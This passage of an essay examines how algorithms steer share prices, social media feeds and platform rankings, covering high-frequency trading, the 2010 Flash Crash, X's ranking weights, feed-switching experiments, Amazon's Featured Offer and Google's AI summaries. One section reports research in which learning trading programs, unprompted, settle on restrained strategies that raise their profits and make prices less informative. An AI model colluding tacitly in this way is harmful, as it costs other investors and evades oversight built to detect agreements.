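High-frequency firms could still be worth their cost if they make prices more accurate. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) tested this with Nasdaq records of 120 shares in 2008 and 2009, which identify the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. A statistical model divided each price movement into a lasting part, which economists usually interpret as information, and a temporary part, which they treat as error. When the high-frequency firms accepted other traders' offers to buy or sell, they tended to buy before lasting rises and sell before lasting falls. They also tended to buy when the price was temporarily too low and sell when it was temporarily too high. Both patterns held on the most volatile days.

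Fast trading therefore moved prices towards their lasting level, but the firms could predict prices no more than three or four seconds ahead. If the information would have become public anyway, the economy gains very little from having it in the price a few seconds early, and slower investors bear the cost. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without the fast firms.

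According to research presented at Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60% to 80% of price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices. In that research they contribute mainly through the offers they post, whereas in the older Nasdaq data the benefit came from the offers they accepted. They also react to other traders more than other traders react to them. So although the machines are often the first to change a quote, they are partly responding to other investors' decisions.

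Those decisions depend on research, and fast trading may make research less profitable. An analyst might spend two months studying a retailer and conclude that its profits will beat expectations. Her fund recovers the cost of her work only if it can buy plenty of shares before the price rises. If programs detect the first few purchases and push the price up, the fund earns less and has less reason to pay for the next study. There is some evidence that programs can do this. Brogaard and colleagues describe work by Hirschey, who found that high-frequency firms' buying in one second predicts other traders' buying afterwards.

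Weller's *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018) studied 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares for three months. It compared how much a share's price moved before a scheduled announcement with how much it jumped when the news came out. If a share ends up £1 higher and 80p of the rise came before the announcement, traders had already found most of the information. By this measure, the amount of information in prices fell by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation (the typical amount of variation) of extra algorithmic trading. The loss appeared as early as a month before the announcement.

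An experiment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American share-market regulator, provides similar evidence. In its Tick Size Pilot, the SEC raised the minimum price step for a randomly chosen group of shares, and algorithmic trading in them fell. Their prices then predicted the next quarter's earnings more accurately, and more people looked up the companies' filings. The larger steps also changed other aspects of their trading, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole effect.

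Weller's result is compatible with the Nasdaq one, because programs can put a known fact into a price within seconds, but somebody has to discover the fact first. Weller's finding matters more to the question of who steers prices. If it is right, people lose some influence over prices because research pays less, even though no machine has learned to do the research better.

### Who could stop the machines on 6 May 2010

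On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the main S&P 500 futures contract had fallen 55% since early morning.

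At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Press coverage reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays had supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. For an earlier sale of the same size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the sale took more than five hours. This time the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would go from selling 900 in the next minute to selling 1,800, even if no new investor had arrived to buy them.

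Volume rose, partly because high-frequency firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster as volume grew and finished in 20 minutes.

A different piece of software, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system, halted the fall in futures by automatically stopping trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then began to recover. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51, as the price rose.

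Many individual shares were still falling. Market makers had built their systems to pause when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could decide whether to continue. The staff now had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of market makers withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With hardly any real offers left, some trades went through at placeholder quotes that nobody had meant to trade on, at prices from one cent to $100,000 a share.

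Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, all those made at least 60% above or below the share's 2:40 price.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". People still had ways to intervene. The fund could have chosen safer settings, market makers could keep their systems switched off, and the exchanges could undo trades afterwards, but none of them could keep the whole market running by hand. The replacement of human market makers is a real precursor of gradual disempowerment, because they could not halt today's exchanges by going on strike. But the wider market still needs investors' money, and in 2010 people withdrew it within minutes when they stopped trusting the prices.

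### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

The SEC responded within weeks by working with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Under the later "limit up, limit down" plan, exchanges reject trades outside a moving price band and pause the share if its price stays at the edge. Market-wide circuit breakers also stop all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., and end trading for the day if it falls 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

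Futures exchanges have even more freedom to halt trading. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's guide, notes that their authority is broad and that the rules generally set no limit on how long a halt can last. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, also lists gentler tools, such as limits that stop a badly priced order before it can trade. People write all these rules in advance, and software usually applies them, because the 2010 market collapsed faster than a committee could meet. A halt gives people time to think, but the same programs go back to setting prices when it ends.

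Halts also don't prevent the races for stale quotes, which happen even on calm days. One remedy is a speed bump, which delays some incoming messages by a fraction of a second. If the exchange delays orders to buy but not cancellations, the market maker in the earlier example can cancel its stale quote before anyone trades on it. Delaying every message equally would leave A five microseconds ahead of B and seven ahead of the market maker, just as before. The design therefore matters, and *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that an exchange may design its speed bump to maximise its profits, which need not mean ending the race.

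Frequent batch auctions remove the advantage of arriving first. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. The market maker's cancellation, sent after 40 microseconds, would easily arrive before the interval ended. If the market maker did not cancel in time, A and B would have to compete on price, because arriving five microseconds earlier would not help. Programs could still post offers and respond to news, so investors would keep the benefits of automation.

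This is a fairly small change to a rule that people wrote and can rewrite. Regulators have ruled on several proposals for speed bumps but have reached no broad agreement. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the races generate billions of dollars a year for a few trading firms and others who profit from the contest, which gives them a strong incentive to keep things as they are. People still have the technical ability to change the system, and the obstacle is mostly the interests of identifiable companies.

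### Programs that learn to hold back

The programs in these races mostly follow strategies that people designed. A program that uses reinforcement learning finds its own strategy by trial and error, and its owner may not know in advance what that strategy will be. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether such programs would compete with each other.

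Traders with valuable information have a reason to limit their trading. In a simplified example, two traders know that a share priced at £10 is really worth £11.20, and every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by 10p. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price reaches £10.80, and each makes £160. If each buys only 300, the price stops at £10.60 and each makes £180. But this restraint is hard to sustain, because either trader could then raise their own profit to £202.50 by buying 450 shares, which would cut the other's to £135.

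Dou and colleagues first modelled a richer version of this game, then simulated it with learning programs as the traders. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and updates it after every result. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still settled on strategies that earned them more than they would have earned by competing, and prices became less informative, as in the example when the price stops at £10.60.

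Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes two ways in which trading programs can all end up trading cautiously. In the first, they punish deviations: when the price suggests that one of them has bought too much, the others trade aggressively for a while, which makes deviating unprofitable. The second needs only a shared bias in how the programs learn. A program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may give up bold trades altogether, and if all the programs learn this way, they all become cautious.

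In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objected that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and the distinction could matter in court, but other investors get the same poor price whether or not there was an agreement.

A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold outside a simulation. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, noted that it concerns how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. Traders constantly enter and leave real markets, and conditions may change before the programs' strategies settle. Q-learning is also far simpler than a language model, so the experiment is weak evidence about how trading systems built on language models would behave. By July 2025 the *American Economic Review* had invited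 Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper.

If programs did learn to hold back in a real market, the existing ways to intervene would be of little use. Investigators who searched the firms' messages for an agreement would find none. Circuit breakers respond to sharp price movements, but in this case prices would tend to move too little. A share might rise to £10.60, for example, when competition would have taken it to £10.80.

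## Engagement-ranked feeds and the direction of attention

Social media feeds guide people's attention, similar to how share prices guide where money goes. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Platforms now typically use a ranking algorithm to decide the order of posts, and it often adds posts from accounts the user has never followed. In the gradual disempowerment argument, culture is one of the things people stop steering, so it matters what these algorithms promote and whether users can undo the effects.

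### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, opens on a ranked feed called For You. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes two main sources of candidate posts. One holds recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other searches the whole platform for posts that match the user's past behaviour. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then estimates the probability that this particular user will like each post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

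score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

X omitted the weights from that document but included them in a much larger release on 13 August 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

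*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to go through X's code, lists some of the weights used to rank posts. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. The model makes about 60 predictions about actions like these for each post. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35.

Suppose a user follows two accounts that don't follow her back. One has posted a holiday photo and the other an insult aimed at a politician. The probabilities below are invented, but the first pair of scores uses X's weights.

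| | Holiday photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she likes it | 20% | 4% |
| Chance she replies | 1% | 4% |
| Chance she reports it | 0 | 0.01% |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| Score with a reply weight of 3 | 0.130 | 0.117 |

The photo scores 0.10 for likes and 0.05 for replies, a total of 0.15. The insult scores 0.02 for likes and 0.20 for replies, and loses 0.023 for the chance of a report. Its total is about 0.20, so it appears first. If X cut the reply weight to 3, the photo would appear first, even with the same posts and the same user.

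X then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which would have lowered the insult's score to 0.147, just below the photo's. If the user and the photographer followed each other, X would add 15 to the reply weight for the photo, doubling its score to 0.30. X also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one busy account doesn't fill the feed.

The weights apply to the predicted probability that a given viewer will like or report a post, not to the likes and reports it has already received. Some users therefore erred in concluding, after dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels out 468 likes. The report weight is large because reports are rare, and a tiny probability would otherwise make almost no difference.

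X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Instead of being told by engineers what makes a post relevant, the model learns this from what people have liked, shared and replied to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of an earlier release, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, explains that two models with different algorithms behave much alike if they learn from the same data, so readers can learn little from the code alone about what a feed will promote.

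People at X still choose the objective, and they can change it by editing numbers in a configuration file. In an earlier list of weights, reproduced by Social Media Today, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engages with had a weight of 75. But in the example, the insult outranks the holiday photo because of users' past behaviour and a reply weight of 5, without anyone at X having to decide that it should.

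Feeds rarely rank posts by engagement alone. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that also subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

The time people spend on something is an unreliable sign that they want more of it, though the usual defence of optimising for engagement is that people spend time on what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that believes this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

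Their model splits the user into two selves. The reflective self has a sense of how much is enough, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self can decide to leave only when an item does not appeal to the impulsive self.

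Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring her nothing and cost her W each. So:

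expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and there is no moreishness (p = 0), the user views 10 items and gains 0.5 from each, for a total benefit of 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, she views 14 items, but the last four reduce her benefit by 4, to 1. If the platform instead leaves p at zero and raises q to about 0.93 by finding content that holds her interest for longer, she again views about 14 items, but her benefit is about 7. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish between these two changes.

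If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen and its figures improve until p reaches five-sixths, at which point the user views 15 items and gains nothing overall. If p rises any further, a visit becomes worse than staying away, and she deletes her account.

This bears on how much protection people get from being needed. A platform cannot run without users, and in the model their ability to leave protects them, but only from ending up worse off than if they had never visited. An engagement-maximising platform that can vary only moreishness will leave them no better off than if they had never visited.

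Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm in their model comes from the platform's mistake about what users' behaviour reveals. A platform that cared only about advertising revenue would have less reason to correct that mistake. The model is deliberately simple: users can accurately predict how much they will get from a visit, and the platform observes little besides session length, whereas real platforms collect much more data. Moreishness is not always bad, since content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. In that case, engagement and user benefit rise together at first and then diverge.

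There is good evidence that the distinction between the two selves is real. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78% set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who were already spending their time as they wished would have had no reason to set these limits.

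### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the best-known experiment on feeds and politics, Guess and co-authors worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

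Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, argue that this shows only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. Ranking could still have political influence, they argue, because joining a ranked feed may have effects that leaving does not reverse. They tested both joining and leaving in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They worked without X's cooperation and recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov.

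Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default. This figure is a share of users and doesn't measure how much of what people view is recommended. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

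Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all these attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of the attitudes.

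The likely reason is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. If they had returned to a chronological feed at the end of the study, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A legal right to opt out of ranking is therefore limited in what it can achieve, because people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to.

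The researchers also collected posts from both feeds through a browser extension that 784 participants ran at the start. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked feed, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked feed, and liberal posts 32% and 33%. The ranked feed still contained more liberal than conservative material, and it moved opinion by changing the mixture.

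In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and co-authors compared the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with the first ten in chronological order. Reuters and the *New York Times* lost the most from ranking, and CNN, the Associated Press and Fox News were also among the biggest losers. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gained the most, with a net increase of 1,236 against 144 for the next account. That gap does not prove that anyone gave him special treatment, because a platform's owner would attract many replies anyway.

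Gauthier and colleagues' result is persuasive, but people who had actively chosen a chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much control they want over what they read. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

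### Why the experiments disagree

Neither switch affected affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), however, Piccardi and co-authors did change it on the same platform, using a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they scrolled. For a week, the extension either raised or lowered posts that expressed any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or hostility towards political opponents.

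The results probably differ because the researchers altered different things. The length of the experiments cannot explain the difference, since one week changed polarisation and seven weeks did not. Piccardi and co-authors specifically moved the posts most likely to make people dislike the other side. Switching between X's two feeds changes almost everything at once, including the amount of entertainment, but raises the share of political posts by only about four percentage points.

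The results also depend on what the researchers measured, because party loyalties and feelings about opponents usually change slowly, while an opinion about a current news story may be less settled. The 2020 study measured political attitudes as well as polarisation, but it only tested taking people off the ranked feed, which had no effect among X users either.

The remaining differences are the platform and the period, as Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and ranking systems. Musk's ownership does not fully explain the conservative tilt, because a study of Twitter's first ranked feed, introduced in 2016, found that it already favoured right-wing content. No published test of switching the algorithm on at other platforms has yet settled how general the effect is. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether suggest that feeds matter there too. Leaving in 2018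 reduced polarisation, and leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Platforms might be able to remove some of the hostility without reducing the time people spend on their feeds. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) describes an experiment in which about 560 American partisans saw either an engagement-ranked feed or a version that moved antidemocratic posts down. Average hostility towards the other party was 74.8 points with the engagement-ranked feed, 69.3 when GPT-4 chose the posts to demote, and 69.0 when people chose them. Participants spent about the same amount of time on all three feeds.

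If that held on a real platform over months, competition for attention would not force companies to promote hostility, and they could change the ranking objective at little cost. But the time users spend in one experiment is a poor guide to a platform's income. The ranked feed did increase engagement on X, so X would probably lose some of its users' time to rivals if it went back to chronological order.

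### Recommendations and self-knowledge

Brown asks how recommendations affect people's ability to be themselves. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another video, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. On this view, a person who wants to watch less but keeps scrolling fails to act as the person she aims to be.

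Brown argues that feeds make this failure more likely because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about second-order desires. If he watches a video for twelve seconds, he may have enjoyed it and want more. He may think such videos are a waste of time, or have watched this one out of contempt, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The software records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to recommend similar videos.

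Brown goes a little far in claiming that the problem exists "by design". X's model also predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested" or mute its author, and X sometimes shows a survey in the feed. These responses show more directly what people want, and Brown favours asking users directly. But they are a small part of what the software learns from.

He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". Friends often notice things about us that we have missed, and a viewing history may reveal things that no friend has noticed.

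The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" in this way. The software bases its recommendations on what similar people have done, and he thinks that when we rely on such statistics about our own minds, we stop making up our minds for ourselves. Brown replies that House did not defer to the software, because its recommendations only prompted a question that she answered herself. That seems right, but the benefit would disappear for someone who simply accepted the label, because they would have let the software answer the question.

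A harder problem is that people may misread why their feeds show them certain posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Farah instead infers that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. Brown concludes that recommendations need explanations if people are to learn from them.

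The code X released looks up a user's IP address, which can indicate a rough location, along with their engagement history and the accounts they follow. Anyone can now read how the weights combine the model's predictions, but this would not give Farah an explanation, because the reasons for a particular prediction lie in patterns the model learned from millions of other people's behaviour.

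## Sellers, creators and publishers who depend on platform rankings

Many shops, news sites and video makers reach their customers through a platform they don't own. A change in the platform's ranking rules can cut their sales even if what they offer hasn't changed, and a drop in ranking can cost a business most of a month's income. A reader loses little when one post drops down a feed, because another takes its place.

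### How Amazon picks the featured offer

Several sellers on Amazon often stock the same product, so Amazon lists their offers together and chooses one to appear beside the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Sellers call this spot the Buy Box, and Amazon now calls the chosen offer the Featured Offer. According to Amazon's guide for sellers, *Maximize your sales potential with the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box)*, the choice depends on price, delivery speed, customer service and stock. Amazon includes shipping in the price and compares it with prices on other websites.

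The software used to work in two steps, first excluding sellers with poor service records and then ranking the remaining offers. Amazon announced in *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements* that it would phase out the first step between July and the end of 2026, though service will still count in the ranking. More sellers will therefore compete for the one featured spot on each product page.

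Nearly 98% of purchases on Amazon go through the Buy Box, which features one seller's offer, according to the *Complaint* (2023) that the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states filed in an antitrust suit against the company. At that rate, if four sellers together sell 200 coffee grinders a week, the featured seller makes about 196 of the sales and the other three share four. The figure somewhat exaggerates the effect of the placement, because shoppers would often have picked the featured offer anyway. But Amazon staff acknowledged that a seller's sales "tank" after it is removed from the Buy Box.

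A seller can lose the Buy Box without a rival winning it. If no offer qualifies, Amazon removes the box, and shoppers have to open a separate list of offers to buy the product. The FTC says Amazon also moves these products down in search results, hides their prices there and excludes them from some advertising. So even a company that is the only seller of its own brand can lose most of its sales.

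### A cheaper price on another site

From at least 2011 until March 2019, Amazon's standard American contract barred sellers from charging less on other websites. Amazon had dropped the clause in Europe in 2013, after competition authorities there, including Germany's, opened investigations. It dropped the clause in the US three months after a senator asked regulators to act.

The FTC alleges that Amazon then used software to enforce the same restriction as the clause. Amazon's web crawlers collect prices from other online shops. If an algorithm finds the same product for even a penny less at a shop on Amazon's list, it disqualifies the seller's offer from the Buy Box. Amazon tells the seller the lower price, but not where it found it. An internal document from the weeks after the contract changed recorded that Amazon's "expectations and policies" were the same as before. If the FTC is right,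 Amazon withdrew the written rule after people objected, but kept enforcing the restriction through a program that sellers cannot read.

A hypothetical example shows how this could raise prices elsewhere. A company sells a lamp on Amazon for $40, pays $18 in fees and keeps $22. Another site charges only $8 in fees per lamp, so the company can sell it there for $30 and still keep $22. It sells 90 lamps a week on Amazon and 10 on the other site. Then Amazon's software detects the $30 price, and the company loses the Buy Box.

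To get it back, the company can cut its Amazon price to $30. If the fees fall in proportion, it keeps $16.50 a lamp and earns $495 a week less on the same sales. It can instead raise the other site's price to $40. Even if all ten customers there leave, it loses only $220 a week, and anyone who stays pays $10 more. The price cut is better only if it brings in at least 17 extra sales a week on Amazon.

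Real sellers use both methods. Daily Maverick (2023) describes a seller named Thompson who lost eligibility and cut his Amazon price by five cents to restore it. In other cases he raises his price on the competing site, or lets his stock there run out, so that Amazon no longer finds a price difference.

The software may also compare the wrong products. In a reply to Amazon's 2026 announcement, one seller complained of losing the Featured Offer for two months because a program had matched the seller's own-brand product, priced at $15 to $18, with an unrelated $4 product. Nobody has verified that account, but several other sellers in the thread describe similar problems with their own brands.

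Amazon replies that it only declines to highlight offers that are not competitively priced, just as no shopkeeper would promote a bad deal. It argues that the FTC's case would have the opposite of its intended effect, because a win would force Amazon to feature higher prices. This defence is strong if the other site's price stays fixed, since a shopper is better off not being steered to a $40 lamp that costs $30 elsewhere, but it is weaker if sellers respond by raising the $30 price. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often sellers do this, which anecdotes from sellers can't establish.

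The Arizona Attorney General (2024) separately alleges that the Buy Box often features Amazon's own offer, or one from a seller who pays for Amazon's warehousing and delivery, even when another seller offers the same product at a lower price with the same delivery time. If true, this would undermine Amazon's defence.

No court has yet decided whether the pricing policy is legal. The FTC trial is due to open on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*), and in October 2026 the judge refused to delay it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). By late November, each side was opposing the other's attempt to narrow the case (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

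California is suing Amazon separately in a state court, which in April 2026 denied the company an early victory. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports that the court found too many unresolved facts about whether the Featured Offer policy promotes or suppresses competition. In August, a judge refused the state's request for an immediate ban on what it calls price-fixing through major brands because the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing, according to Koenig (2026), in *Amazon Beats Calif AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*.

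### Whether Amazon favours its own brands

Amazon also sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, so it ranks its competitors' goods alongside its own. If a platform gives its own products a better position than they merit, regulators call this self-preferencing.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches, the results and the products' characteristics. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar recorded characteristics. This boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products.

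By contrast, *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) compared Amazon Basics with other sellers' private-label substitutes and found almost no favouritism after accounting for attributes that can legitimately affect a recommendation.

The two results may differ because researchers have to decide which differences between products justify a better rank. If Amazon's batteries appear higher because shoppers trust the brand more, and the data do not include trust, a fair ranking looks biased. A study that adjusts for the number of reviews could also understate the bias, if Amazon's batteries gained many of their reviews because Amazon had already placed them near the top.

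Changes in ranking over time are easier to interpret, because a product's unmeasured qualities rarely change suddenly. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) tracks rankings over time using more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions better on average than others with similar basic characteristics. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Soon afterwards, Amazon's advantage fell from 30 positions to 20, while the positions of other major brands did not change.

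This is the best evidence that a regulator changed a ranking, but the timing does not prove that the law caused the advantage to shrink. The remaining advantage of 20 positions may reflect quality rather than bias. The advantage also shrank outside Europe, where the law doesn't apply. If the law was the cause, officials in Brussels also helped sellers in countries that had passed no such rule.

Shoppers may gain little from such a change. In a later field experiment, reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's brands from shoppers. People bought similar products and did not search harder or go to other sites, but the researchers estimated that removing the brands would lower consumer surplus, the benefit shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4%. Moving the brands down the results produced no gain either, because some shoppers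 prefer them. According to the researchers' disclosure, Farronato's and Fradkin's universities funded the research, and Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after completing it.

The experiment is about shoppers' welfare and does not measure what a competing seller loses by appearing ten places lower. A ranking can suit shoppers even if that seller has no say in it.

### Search visits and AI summaries

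Publishers depend on Google in much the same way. Google revises its ranking software several times a year, and a site that falls from the first page of results to the third loses most of its search readers. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its search traffic after such changes. It had no contract with Google to enforce and no other source of readers on that scale. The loss does not prove that the ranking is unfair, because any change that moves one page up moves another down.

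An AI summary can reduce a site's visits even if its search ranking stays the same. Google's AI Overviews answer a question at the top of the results using text from several websites, so readers may not need to open any of them.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. These adults made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

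Per 1,000 searches, that is about 150 clicks on ordinary results when there is no summary, and about 90 clicks on ordinary results and summary links combined when there is one. The whole difference can't be attributed to the summaries, because Pew observed people's normal searches and did not show summaries at random. Google showed summaries for 8% of searches of one or two words but for 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a newspaper probably wants to visit it, while someone who types a long question may want only a short answer.

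Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were roughly stable from year to year and that their average quality had risen, but she published no figures that outsiders could check.

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the US. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published these figures in January 2026, using data from Chartbeat, a company that measures website audiences. The US figure probably overstates the lasting loss, because there was a presidential election in November 2024. The figures are consistent with Reid's claim, because Google's total could hold steady if forums and video sites gained the visits that news sites lost.

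Google's summaries come closer to the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment than the Buy Box does, because they replace something people used to get from the publisher. Google still needs reporters to produce the news it summarises, but it no longer has to send them a reader each time it uses their work. In 2025, a publisher that kept an article out of the summaries also had to give up the text extract below its ordinary search link. A newspaper that did this alone would lose readers to its rivals and have little effect on Google.

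### Video makers after a change at YouTube

Creators whose income depends on views have the same problem, and a change at YouTube let researchers measure how they responded. In January 2020, under a settlement with American regulators, YouTube stopped using viewers' personal data on videos made for children. This ended personalised advertising on those videos and limited YouTube's ability to match them with viewers.

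*COPPAcalypse? The YouTube Settlement's Impact on Kids Content*, by Johnson, Lin, Cooper and Zhong, compares children's channels with other channels before and after the settlement took effect, using about 5,000 of the top American channels. Children's creators produced 13% less content than they otherwise would have and moved towards videos for other audiences. Views of their channels fell by about a fifth.

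The drop in output could have come from lower advertising income, worse matching of videos to viewers, or both, because the two changed at the same time. The study also found that views became more concentrated on the biggest children's channels, which suggests that many smaller creators had depended on personalised recommendations to find viewers.

### Access and dependence

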